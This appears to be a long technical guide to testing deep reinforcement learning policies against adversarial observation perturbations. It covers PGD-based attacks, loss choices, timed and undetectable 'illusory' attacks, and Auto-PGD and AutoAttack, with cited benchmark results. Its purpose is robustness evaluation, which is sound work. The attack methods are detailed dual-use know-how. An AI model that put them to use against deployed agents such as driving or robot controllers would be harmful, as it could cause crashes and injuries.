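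Someone who tampers with a video feed can alter each frame only once. To model this, PGD should hold the three stored frames fixed, including any earlier perturbations, and search only over the newest frame. For an Atari policy, this reduces the search from 28,224 values to 7,056. In code, the difference can depend only on whether the attack is applied before or after the component that stacks the frames, so a mistake is easy to miss.

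The restriction weakens the attacker but does not make the policy safe. One of Tekgul and Marchal's attacks computes a single perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame as it arrives, so it never needs to rewrite earlier ones. With ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, attacks computed in advance cut the return in Atari games by up to 100%.

They also object that iterative attacks are too slow and need to query the agent repeatedly. At 60 frames per second, an attacker has about 17 milliseconds per frame, and each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. The query objection applies less to PGD, because a white-box attacker can run the whole search on their own copy of the network. A tester can pause a simulator for as long as the search takes, so results obtained that way assume an attacker with a fast enough computer.

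### Attacking every step or only some

An episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ choices of when to attack. Attacking at every step is the simplest choice and suits a worst-case test. An attacker who may perturb every step can also leave some alone, so the best attack with no limit on the number of steps is at least as harmful as the best attack with one. This isn't guaranteed for a particular attack such as PGD, which may do more damage when it skips some steps, because a perturbation can change an action without making it worse.

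The main argument for a limit is that frequent attacks are easier to detect. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the problem as minimising the return with at most Γ perturbed steps. Solving it exactly is impractical, so they used a simple rule based on how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

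c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

The attack perturbs a frame only when c(s), which measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others, reaches a threshold β. For DQN agents, a softmax first turns the Q-values into the probabilities used to compute c(s). In Pong, the agent has little preference while the ball is far away, and perturbing those frames has no effect on the score. When the ball is close, the preference is strong, and one wrong move loses the point.

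"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games, with perturbations that pushed the agent towards its least preferred action. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them.

That figure doesn't carry over to every task. Sun, Liu and colleagues used a similar rule, based on the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, with a different attack that repaints frames using an image generator. Against an undefended DQN agent, the average scores were:

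| Task | No attack | Attack on up to 25% of steps | Attack on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 1.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −354.0 |

In Pong, attacking a quarter of the steps was enough, but in Freeway and Doom the limited attack did far less damage. A likely reason is that each point in Pong depends on a few moments near the paddle, while in the other games the agent can recover between attacks. Lin and colleagues' rule also measures the agent's confidence, which is only a proxy for how much its choice affects the return, because an agent can be very sure of its choice in a state where every action leads to the same return.

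### What the attacker wants

Most tests assume that the attacker tries to minimize the policy's return. The tester then doesn't have to define a separate objective, and policies for the same task are easy to compare. But the return may not reflect what the tester cares about. A delivery robot that completes its rounds and hits one pedestrian could still have a high return if the reward function gives collisions little weight. In that case, the tester can give the attacker its own reward, such as 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise, and leave the rest of the SA-MDP unchanged.

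An attacker may also want to steer the agent to a particular state. Lin and colleagues called this an enchanting attack. They trained a model to predict future video frames and used it to search for a sequence of actions that would end near the target. They then perturbed the current frame so that the agent would take the first action in the sequence, and searched again from the resulting state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model was less accurate.

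The target states came from a random sequence of actions, so they were not especially dangerous. The experiment shows that an attacker can control where an agent goes, which is more serious than lowering its score. This control also requires more knowledge, since the attacker needs a good model of the environment as well as the weights.

### Harmful changes outside the ball

The small ε-ball is meant to contain the changes that an observer would overlook. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that it does this badly. She applied ordinary image changes to the frames of five Atari games: brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, compression artefacts and slight changes of perspective. None of these changes used information about the policy. In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees cut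 the agent's score by 99.7%. Across the games, these changes did about as much damage as an optimised attack, and often more.

Many of these changes lie far outside the usual ball. When a bright object on a black background moves by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change by up to 255 grey levels, but the two frames look almost the same to a person. Korkmaz measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's internal activations and tends to match human judgement. In Pong, the perspective change scored 0.014 and the optimised attack 0.613, where lower means more similar.

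Korkmaz also tested agents trained to resist perturbations inside the ball, including a version of SA-DQN, whose training penalises changes in its output under small input changes. At the settings used for the ordinary agents, most of the image changes severely reduced these agents' performance too. Over a range of brightness settings, their performance collapsed while the ordinary agent's barely fell. Korkmaz concludes that this kind of training makes policies less robust overall. Her results clearly show that robustness inside the ball does not carry over to natural changes, but her broader conclusion is less certain because the comparison at fixed settings covers only two games and includes an exception. In BankHeist, blur hardly affected the SA-DQN agent but severely reduced the ordinary agent's performance.

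### Attacks that stay consistent over time

A perturbation that looks harmless in each frame may still give itself away over several. If a pole appears to swing left in one observation and right in the next, something is wrong, even if each reading is plausible by itself. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore put the limit on the whole sequence of observations and actions. Their attacker minimises the return subject to

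KL( ρ(clean) ‖ ρ(attacked) ) ≤ ε

Here ρ is the probability distribution over the sequences the agent experiences, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart. This ε limits how detectable the attack is, rather than how much pixel values change. When ε is zero, no statistical test can tell the two distributions apart better than guessing.

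Their example is a one-step task that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. An unrestricted attacker always shows the agent the wrong state. The agent then sees state 1 two thirds of the time, and could notice the change after enough episodes. An undetectable attacker always shows the wrong state in state 1, but does so only half the time in state 2. The agent then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The undetectable attacker does less damage. The agent's expected return is 1 without an attack, 0 under the unrestricted attack and 1/6 under the undetectable one.

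In four simulated control tasks, an automatic detector with a 3% false alarm rate caught conventional attacks nearly every time but rarely caught illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also spotted the conventional attacks, but flagged the illusory ones about as often as normal behaviour. Ten participants are too few to show that people can't tell illusory attacks from normal behaviour. The detector results are stronger evidence, although the fairly large ℓ₂ budget of 0.2 in the main comparison probably made the conventional attacks easier to catch.

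### Changing what the picture means

Sun, Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, that attacks within a norm ball hardly change what an image shows. In a driving simulator, a PGD perturbation of 15 grey levels added visible noise but left the pedestrians in place. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a realistic frame with a different meaning. One version removes the pedestrians from the crossing. Another shows the car an imaginary journey in which it has already passed them.

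One comparison of the attacks used a Freeway agent with a defence that cleans up its observations using a diffusion model. PGD left the agent's score at 30.0 with a budget of one grey level and 29.0 with fifteen, so the larger budget barely helped the attacker. Rotating the image by one degree left the score at 27.2. SHIFT left it at 21.8 when altering the real scene and 10.6 when showing an imaginary one. However, PGD may also have failed because of gradient masking, which this kind of defence can cause.

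The same work identifies three goals an attacker would like to meet at once: changing the meaning of the scene, staying consistent with what the agent saw before, and staying close to the truth. Small norm-bounded perturbations meet only the last two. SHIFT gives up some consistency when it makes a pedestrian suddenly vanish. It gives up closeness to the truth when it shows the agent an imaginary journey, which the agent could detect from a single look at the true state.

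### Why testers still use the norm ball

The norm ball remains useful because anyone can check whether an attack stayed within it, by subtracting the clean observation from the altered one and comparing the largest difference with ε. Clipping enforces the limit exactly, and the ball's simple shape makes it possible to compute robustness certificates. Two laboratories that use the same ε in the same units allow the same perturbations.

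The alternatives are harder to measure. Sun, Liu and colleagues define a realistic image as one close to some state that the environment can produce. The set of such states is usually unknown, so they measure realism with a neural network trained on clean frames. Another laboratory would train a different network and get a different limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise have to estimate their divergence, because computing it exactly is impractical in all but the simplest tasks.

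A policy that fails inside a small ball, for example by losing every game at one grey level, also fails under any broader threat model that includes the ball. The objections apply mainly to policies that pass, since a good score under PGD is no evidence of how a policy handles rotation, brightness changes or a missing pedestrian. Natural image changes are easy to test because they need no gradients and have only one or two settings each. A tester can run the policy at rotations from 0 to 5 degrees and shifts of one or two pixels, and report those scores separately from the PGD result.

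## Choosing what the attack maximises

PGD works by increasing a loss, but a policy's observations have no correct labels from which to compute one. The attacker wants to lower the return, but PGD usually can't follow the return's gradient because rewards come from an environment that rarely provides derivatives. The tester therefore has to choose a substitute loss that depends only on networks the attacker can differentiate and that tends to rise as the return falls. All the losses below measure a perturbation's effect on the current decision, but each uses a different definition of a bad decision.

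### Lowering the probability of the preferred action

The simplest choice is −log π(a\*|o′), the loss from the first Atari experiments, where a\* is the action the policy picks on the clean observation. Write z(a) for the network's output for action a before the softmax and p(a) for its probability afterwards. The gradient of the loss is then

∇L = −(1 − p(a\*)) ∇z(a\*) + Σ p(a) ∇z(a)

where the sum runs over all the other actions. Each step pushes the output for a\* down and the other outputs up, in proportion to their current probabilities. Most of the upward push goes to the runner-up.

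In a well-trained policy, the second-ranked action is often nearly as good as the top-ranked one. This is why the loss failed in the earlier invented example, where it moved the agent from an action worth 10 to one worth 9 instead of the one worth 0. The loss works better when every alternative is much worse, for example when a Pong ball is about to pass the paddle. It also requires no critic, so it is usually the first loss to try on a policy with discrete actions.

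### Softmax saturation

The factor 1 − p(a\*) in the gradient causes a numerical problem. Suppose that a network gives three actions the outputs (10, 9, 0), and a second network gives them (100, 90, 0). Both choose the first action, but the gradients differ greatly in size:

| Outputs | 1 − p(a\*) | Logit-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.27 | −0.1 |
| (100, 90, 0) | 0.00005 | −0.1 |

For a DQN agent, the difference may be only a matter of units. Its outputs are estimated returns, so multiplying every reward in the game by ten would turn the first row into the second without changing the best action in any state.

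PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm in itself. The attack fails when values in the calculation become too small for the computer to represent. With outputs of (1000, 900, 0), 1 − p(a\*) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is below the normal range of single-precision arithmetic. The computed gradient can then be exactly zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and the policy looks robust. Attacks that use the raw gradient, or add noise to it, begin to fail before the gradient gets this small.

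*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, describes an image classifier for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the classifier's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work much better.

They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs ("logits" is another name for the outputs before the softmax):

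DLR = −(z(a\*) − largest other z) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest outputs. The numerator is the preferred action's output minus the largest output among the other actions, and the denominator measures the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all outputs by ten multiplies both by ten, so the loss is −0.1 in both rows of the table. The loss becomes positive once another action has the largest output.

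The loss needs at least three actions, since otherwise there is no third-largest output. A targeted version, which pushes towards a chosen action t, needs four:

targeted DLR = −(z(a\*) − z(t)) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

If the denominator were still z₁ − z₃ and t were the third-ranked action, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would be stuck at −1. LunarLander has four actions, so both versions work there. Freeway has three, which rules out the targeted version, and CartPole, a pole-balancing task, has two, which rules out both. In such cases, the tester can drop the denominator and maximise the plain difference between the rival's output and the preferred action's. This difference involves no softmax that could saturate, and its scale rarely matters with sign-based steps.

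Croce and Hein tested PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Under their best version of PGD, average accuracy fell to 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the plain difference and 48.5% with DLR. Switching to ordinary PGD with momentum changed these averages by at most two points, so the loss mattered more than the optimiser.

For policies, DLR solves only the numerical problem. It still pushes towards the most likely alternative action, even if that action is harmless. And if the policies in the table's two rows sample their actions instead of always taking the most likely one, they behave differently. The first chooses another action about a quarter of the time, and the second almost never does.

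### Pushing towards the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. Their loss uses a critic to identify the worst action:

minimise −log π(a_w|o′), where a_w is the action with the lowest Q(o, a)

In the invented example, a_w is the action worth 0, and this loss correctly selects the observation that ruins the episode. A DQN agent's outputs are already Q-values, so it needs no separate critic.

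The group tested the idea on CartPole and on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill. Their attack computed one gradient, tried several random step lengths along it, and kept the altered observation whose resulting action had the lowest Q-value in the true state. This did more damage than FGSM with the loss from the Atari experiments. But random noise with the same Q-value check also beat FGSM, and even beat repeated gradient steps on the group's own loss without the check. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from checking the candidates, which is easy to do well in these tasks because CartPole has only four inputs and Mountain Car two.

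The worst action may also be out of reach. If no observation within the budget makes the policy choose it, the attack can spend its whole budget raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 while a slightly less harmful action was available. A softer loss avoids this by minimising the expected Q-value of whatever the policy does:

minimise Σ π(a|o′) Q(o, a)

Both losses depend on the critic's estimates for bad actions. A trained agent rarely takes such actions, so these may be the critic's least accurate estimates.

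### Critic attacks on continuous actions

A robot's policy outputs a vector of numbers, so there is no list of actions from which to pick the worst. The attacker can instead lower the critic's estimate directly by following its gradient back through the policy. In the form that Zhang and colleagues recommend, with signed steps, the update is

sᵏ⁺¹ = Π( sᵏ − α · sign(∇ Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))) )

Here s⁰ is the true state, sᵏ is the altered observation after k steps, and the gradient is with respect to sᵏ. The first argument of Q must stay at s⁰, because the robot will carry out the action π(sᵏ) in the true state. Pattanaik and colleagues took the gradient of Q(sᵏ, π(sᵏ)) instead. By the chain rule, that gradient has two parts:

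∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

The first part describes how much worse the robot's situation would be if the false observation were true, but the attacker can't make it true. Only the second part describes how the false observation changes the action.

An invented example shows that the extra part can reverse the attack. A robot is at distance s from a ledge and moves towards it at speed a. Near the current state, Q(s, a) = 5s − 2a, so distance is good and speed is bad. The policy drives at a speed equal to the distance it observes. The true distance is 1 and the budget is 0.1:

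| What the attack minimises | Observed distance | Speed | Minimised quantity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 3.0 |
| Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ)) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Q(sᵏ, π(sᵏ)) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The correct attack makes the ledge look farther away, so the robot speeds up. The incorrect attack makes it look closer. This lowers the minimised quantity more than the correct attack does, but the robot slows down and is better off than without an attack.

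Pattanaik and colleagues' algorithm has a partial safeguard because it evaluates its candidates with Q at the true state. It would reject every candidate in the third row's direction but would never search in the direction that works. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected gradient more successful. In code, the corrected version passes the clean observation to the critic and the altered one to the policy, as Schott and colleagues do in their attack on a simulated running robot.

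Testers who have only V(s), as with PPO, sometimes minimise V(sᵏ) instead. For a deterministic policy, V(s) equals Q(s, π(s)), so this is the same mistake. In the ledge example, V(s) = 3s, and minimising it again slows the robot down. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still uses attacks that minimise Q for SAC agents and V for PPO agents, alongside stronger attacks.

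A critic can also estimate quantities other than the return, such as safety cost. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an attack that maximises a critic's prediction of this cost. This objective suits a tester who cares more about collisions than about the return.

### Maximal action difference

Zhang and colleagues also proposed an attack that needs no critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack changes the policy's output as much as possible, measured by the KL divergence between the action distributions on the clean and altered observations. Policies for continuous actions usually output a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ. If Σ doesn't depend on the observation, the attack maximises

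D(s′) = (μ(s′) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s′) − μ(s))

When Σ is diagonal, this loss is the sum of the squared changes in each part of the action, each divided by that part's variance. A shift of 0.1 in a joint with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as much as a shift of 0.5 in a joint with a standard deviation of 0.5. For these policies, lowering the probability of the preferred action gives the same loss, up to constants.

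The motivation is a theorem that bounds how much return an attacker can take away:

largest loss of value ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R| · D_TV

D_TV is the largest total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the action distribution can change within the budget. The theorem shows that a policy whose actions barely change is safe, but not that a large change in the actions does harm. The bound is also very loose. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in these experiments, the right-hand side is about 19,800 times the largest reward, multiplied by D_TV, while no attack can reduce the value by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is informative only when D_TV is below about 0.01.

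In the ledge example, observed distances of 0.9 and 1.1 change the speed by the same amount, so MAD rates them equally, although one helps the robot and the other hurts it. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that an agent can often take different actions and still do about as well in the long run. In their example, perturbing all of a four-wheeled robot's sensor readings evenly shifted its path only slightly, and it still reached the goal. Concentrating the same budget on the readings from the front made it run into hazards and miss the goal.

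### The zero gradient at the clean observation

MAD also has a trap for anyone who starts PGD from the clean observation. The gradient of D is

∇D(s′) = 2 J(s′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s′) − μ(s))

where J is the matrix of derivatives of μ. At s′ = s the last bracket is zero, so the whole gradient is exactly zero, whatever the network. Its sign is zero too. The attack takes a step of length zero, computes the same gradient again, and never moves, however many steps the tester allows. The result is a clean run of the policy under the label "MAD attack".

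The same thing happens with any smooth measure of distance between the two outputs, including the squared distance used in the telesurgery experiments, because the distance is smallest when the observations are identical. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Starting from a random point in the box also works.

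The random start then influences which way the attack goes. In the ledge example, a start slightly above 1 leads to 1.1 and a start slightly below 1 leads to 0.9. A single run therefore has only an even chance of doing harm, which is one reason to use restarts.

Critic attacks can come close to the same problem. Methods such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) train the policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value, where ∂Q/∂a is zero. In practice, the policy rarely chooses exactly that action, so the gradient is usually small but not zero.

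### DAPGD, a distribution-aware attack

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises a common way of applying PGD to continuous actions. This method samples one action from the policy on the clean observation and another on the altered observation, and maximises the squared distance between them. Part of that distance is sampling noise. When the perturbation moves the policy's mean by much less than the policy's spread, this noise can largely determine the direction of each step.

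Their attack, DAPGD (distribution-aware projected gradient descent), compares whole distributions using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

L = −ln ∫ √( π(a|s′) π(a|s) ) da

It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the observation, so it avoids the zero gradient. They tested it on three simulated driving tasks with agents trained by TRPO, at ε = 0.1. The average returns below use the better of 50 and 100 steps for each attack:

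| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| PGD on sampled actions | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| TPGD | 20.3 | 33.8 | 6.5 |
| DAPGD | 20.0 | 33.4 | 5.4 |

DAPGD was the strongest attack on all three tasks. Duan and colleagues report that, on average, it reduced the return by 18.67% more than the best alternative. That average comes mostly from Button, where the advantage was about 45%, compared with about 6% in Goal and 5% in Circle. The closest competitor, TPGD, also maximises a distance between output distributions. The results therefore support comparing distributions instead of sampled actions, but they are weaker evidence for the Bhattacharyya distance.

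The reported advantage against agents retrained on PGD examples was 25.38%. This figure is calculated from drops relative to the return under the PGD attack used in that training, not the return without an attack.

DAPGD is also closely related to MAD. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The gradients have the same signs, so the two attacks would take identical steps if they used the same start and step size. They can differ only if the policy's covariance changes with the observation. In one task, Duan and colleagues found that maximising the Bhattacharyya distance did more damage than maximising KL, which must be due to either such a policy or chance. Their seven baselines did not include MAD or Robust Sarsa.

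### Robust Sarsa: a critic trained for the attack

A tester who has only V, or who doubts the critic left over from training, can train a new one. The policy is fixed, so this is much easier than training an agent. Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa (RS) attack runs the policy without perturbations, records each state, action and reward along with the next state and action, and fits a network Q to minimise

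Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

Here s′ is the true next state. The first sum is the usual error for learning Q from experience. It measures how far the estimated value of an action is from the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second sum penalises the critic if a tiny change in the action causes a large change in its estimate. Without this penalty, the critic can itself have adversarial examples, and the attack may find an action that the critic gives a very low value but that is harmless in the environment. After training, the attack uses this Q in the corrected update, with s⁰ as the first argument.

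The penalty usually makes the attack stronger. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, undefended PPO agents scored 2,757 under the attack without the penalty and 779 with it. In Walker2d, the scores were 2,225 and 914. Humanoid was an exception, with scores of 716 without the penalty and 1,036 with it. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the critic that lowered the score most, which is legitimate when searching for a worst case.

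RS needs more access than MAD, because the tester must run the policy and see its rewards. The RS critic also estimates the return as if the attack stopped after the current step. Suppose a robot can stop for a reward of 6 or continue to a fork where one turn earns 10 and the other earns 0. The unattacked policy continues and earns 10, so an accurate critic values continuing at 10 and stopping at 6. A critic attack therefore makes the robot stop, for a return of 6. An attacker who let it continue and then changed the turn would reduce the return to 0. Sun, Zheng and colleagues used small environments like this to prove that the preferred-action loss, the worst-action loss, minimising Q and MAD can all miss the most harmful attack.

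### The same agent under different losses

Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on undefended PPO agents, with 50 episodes for each score. The "V attack" minimises the value of the altered observation:

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | V attack | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
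| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

In Walker2d, the choice of loss alone changes whether the policy looks robust, with an average drop of 3% under MAD and 80% under RS. Under MAD, the standard deviation across episodes rose from 38 to 716, so the robot probably fell in a few episodes and walked normally in the rest.

No simple rule predicts which of the weaker losses will work. MAD was nearly as strong as RS in Humanoid but did no more damage than random noise in Walker2d. The V attack was useless in two tasks but cut the Hopper score by 43%, perhaps because observations typical of bad states tend to trigger actions that are wrong in the true state. A loss that sums MAD's distance and the RS critic's estimate gave the lowest scores in Hopper (734) and Humanoid (884).

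Sun, Zheng and colleagues later attacked the same PPO agents and got different scores, but the attacks ranked in the same order. In Walker2d, random noise reduced the score from 4,472 to 3,007, MAD to 2,869 and RS to 1,336.

The choice of loss also affects how good a defence looks. SA-PPO, the PPO counterpart of SA-DQN, penalises changes in the action distribution. MAD maximises the same quantity, so a test that uses only MAD judges the defence by the criterion it was trained to meet. In Hopper, one version of this training raised the score under MAD from 1,505 to 3,443, close to the agent's unattacked score of 3,704. Under RS, the score rose only from 779 to 1,236.

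On Atari games, Sun, Zheng and colleagues found yet another ranking. These are some of their average scores for DQN agents, with budgets of 0.00075 or less:

| Game | No attack | Preferred-action loss | Minimise Q | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 130 |

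The preferred-action loss, the crudest of the three, did the most damage in six of the seven DQN games, and minimising Q did the most in RoadRunner. With budgets this small, the attacker can probably flip only close decisions, and the second-ranked action is the easiest to reach. But the preferred-action attack took one full-sized step while the others took ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. MAD did more damage than the preferred-action loss in Seaquest against an agent trained with a different method (A2C) and at a larger budget. The agent scored 46 under MAD and 356 under the preferred-action loss.

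The case against minimising V is less clear for agents with memory. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, which acts on an internal state built from its past observations. In a simulated walking task with a budget of 24 grey levels, MAD lowered the return by 1.84%, while their own attack, which minimises the critic's value of the altered observation, lowered it by 26.07%. A false observation enters such an agent's memory and can affect many later actions, so the argument based on a single decision doesn't account for all of the damage. But their attack also smooths its perturbations over time, and a single precomputed perturbation, added unchanged to every frame, lowered the return by 23.25%. Consistency from frame to frame may therefore explain more of the damage than the choice of V.

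## Running PGD and checking that it worked

PGD follows the gradient of a loss, but it still has to find an observation where that loss is high. If the search stops too early or follows useless gradients, the policy's return doesn't drop and the policy looks robust. A tester can lower this risk by letting the search run long enough and move far enough, and can then run checks that a working attack should pass.

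### PGD inside an episode

The pseudocode below attacks a fixed policy at every time step. L is the chosen loss, K the number of PGD steps, α the step size and R the number of restarts.

```
for each episode:
    o ← first observation from the environment;  G ← 0
    until the episode ends:
        best ← o;  best_loss ← L(o)
        repeat R times:
            x ← o + uniform noise between −ε and ε
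            clip x to the legal range
            for k = 1 to K:
                compute L(x) and its gradient g with respect to x
                if L(x) > best_loss:  best ← x;  best_loss ← L(x)
                x ← x + α · sign(g)
                clip x to within ε of o, then to the legal range
            check the final x against best in the same way
        a ← the policy's action on best
        o, r ← result of executing a in the environment
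        G ← G + r
    record G
report the average of G
```

If the policy stacks several frames, x holds only the newest one.

The search runs on a copy of the policy, a setup that the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes. A policy with recurrent memory needs the copy because each observation it processes changes its memory. The search has to reset the copy's memory to the real policy's current memory before every trial. Otherwise, the attack optimises against a policy that has already processed dozens of trial observations.

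Keeping the highest-loss point matters because all sign steps have the same length, so the search can overshoot a maximum and end at a lower loss. The pseudocode in Wang's paper returns a late point of the search, regardless of its loss. Returning the best point takes one extra forward pass per restart. It also guarantees that, from the same starting points, extra steps never lower the loss the attack reaches on a given observation.

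A tester with a critic can keep the point with the lowest Q-value instead of the one with the highest loss. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) includes one such attack, which takes FGSM steps from several random starts and keeps the result with the lowest estimated Q-value.

### Steps, step size and starting point

The settings interact in the Atari attack that Zhang and colleagues used. The attack takes ten steps of ε/10 from the clean frame, where ε is one grey level, so a pixel uses its full budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign differs at one step, the pixel ends 0.8 levels from its true value, and if it differs at three, 0.4 levels. Rounding to whole grey levels would erase the 0.4-level change.

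Adding a random start to this setting would weaken the attack in the simplest case, where the loss is linear and every gradient sign stays constant. From the clean frame, all pixels reach the correct edge of the box. From a random start, a pixel that begins in the wrong half of its range is more than ε from the correct edge, so ten steps of ε/10 can't take it there. On average, pixels end up only 0.75ε from their clean values in the right direction. With a random start, the number of steps times the step size should therefore be at least 2ε, and preferably several times that.

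*Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses 20 steps of ε/4, a random start and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image. A value can cross the whole box in eight of these steps, which leaves twelve for changing direction. Croce and Hein compared fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 image classifiers, each with and without momentum. Steps of ε/4 with momentum did best most often. Taking 20 or more steps of ε/4 is therefore a reasonable default for policies too, although nobody has done a comparison of this size on them.

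The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with fixed step sizes for 1,000 steps, the loss usually levelled off early, at lower values than a better-controlled search reached.

### The cost of a test

Simulated robots often run for 1,000 time steps per episode. Over 50 episodes, ten-step PGD without restarts needs

50 × 1,000 × 10 = 500,000

gradient evaluations. If each takes a millisecond, that is about eight minutes. Twenty steps and three restarts bring the count to 3 million, or 50 minutes. If the policy contains randomness and the attack averages 20 gradients at every step, the count reaches 60 million and the test takes about 17 hours.

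Restarts and separate episodes can run in parallel on a graphics processor, but the time steps within an episode must run in order, because each observation depends on the action the policy took under attack at the previous step. A tester can therefore use a moderate attack during the episodes and run a much stronger one on a few hundred saved observations. If the stronger attack reaches much higher losses on those observations, the moderate one was too weak.

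### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the tester has to choose only the number of steps. Each update first takes an ordinary sign step to a point z, and then mixes in part of the previous move:

z = Π( xᵏ + η · sign(∇L(xᵏ)) )

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + 0.75 (z − xᵏ) + 0.25 (xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) )

The second line adds momentum, which keeps the search from reversing completely whenever a gradient changes sign. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the box, so the first step sends every value with a nonzero gradient to an edge. The search then explores distant parts of the box before it settles.

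For a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a search that keeps overshooting. At step 22, for example, η is halved if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second detects repeating cycles of three small rises and one large fall, in which 75% of the steps raise the loss but the search makes no progress. After each halving, the attack continues from the best point it has found, using the smaller steps.

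Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the plain difference of outputs and 35 with the DLR loss. The gains were small on average. The main practical benefit is that testers don't have to tune the step size for each network, which is useful when they compare several agents. Where Auto-PGD lost, a fixed step of 2ε was usually best and the classifier's gradients were misleading.

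Auto-PGD also works with the losses for continuous actions, since it needs only a loss value and a gradient. But it makes little sense for a run of ten steps, because the checkpoints would be only one to three steps apart. The shortest runs that Croce and Hein tried had 25 steps.

### AutoAttack

Even a well-tuned gradient search fails if the gradient is useless. AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks with different weaknesses and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

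- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run against each of the nine most likely wrong classes
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 classifiers without randomness, it found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. In a separate test of nine randomised cases, accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure in seven.

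Results on individual classifiers show why one attack is not enough. On one classifier, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy and the DLR version left 0%. On another, FAB left the accuracy unchanged at 79.3%, the two Auto-PGD attacks left 40% and 32%, and Square Attack left 20%.

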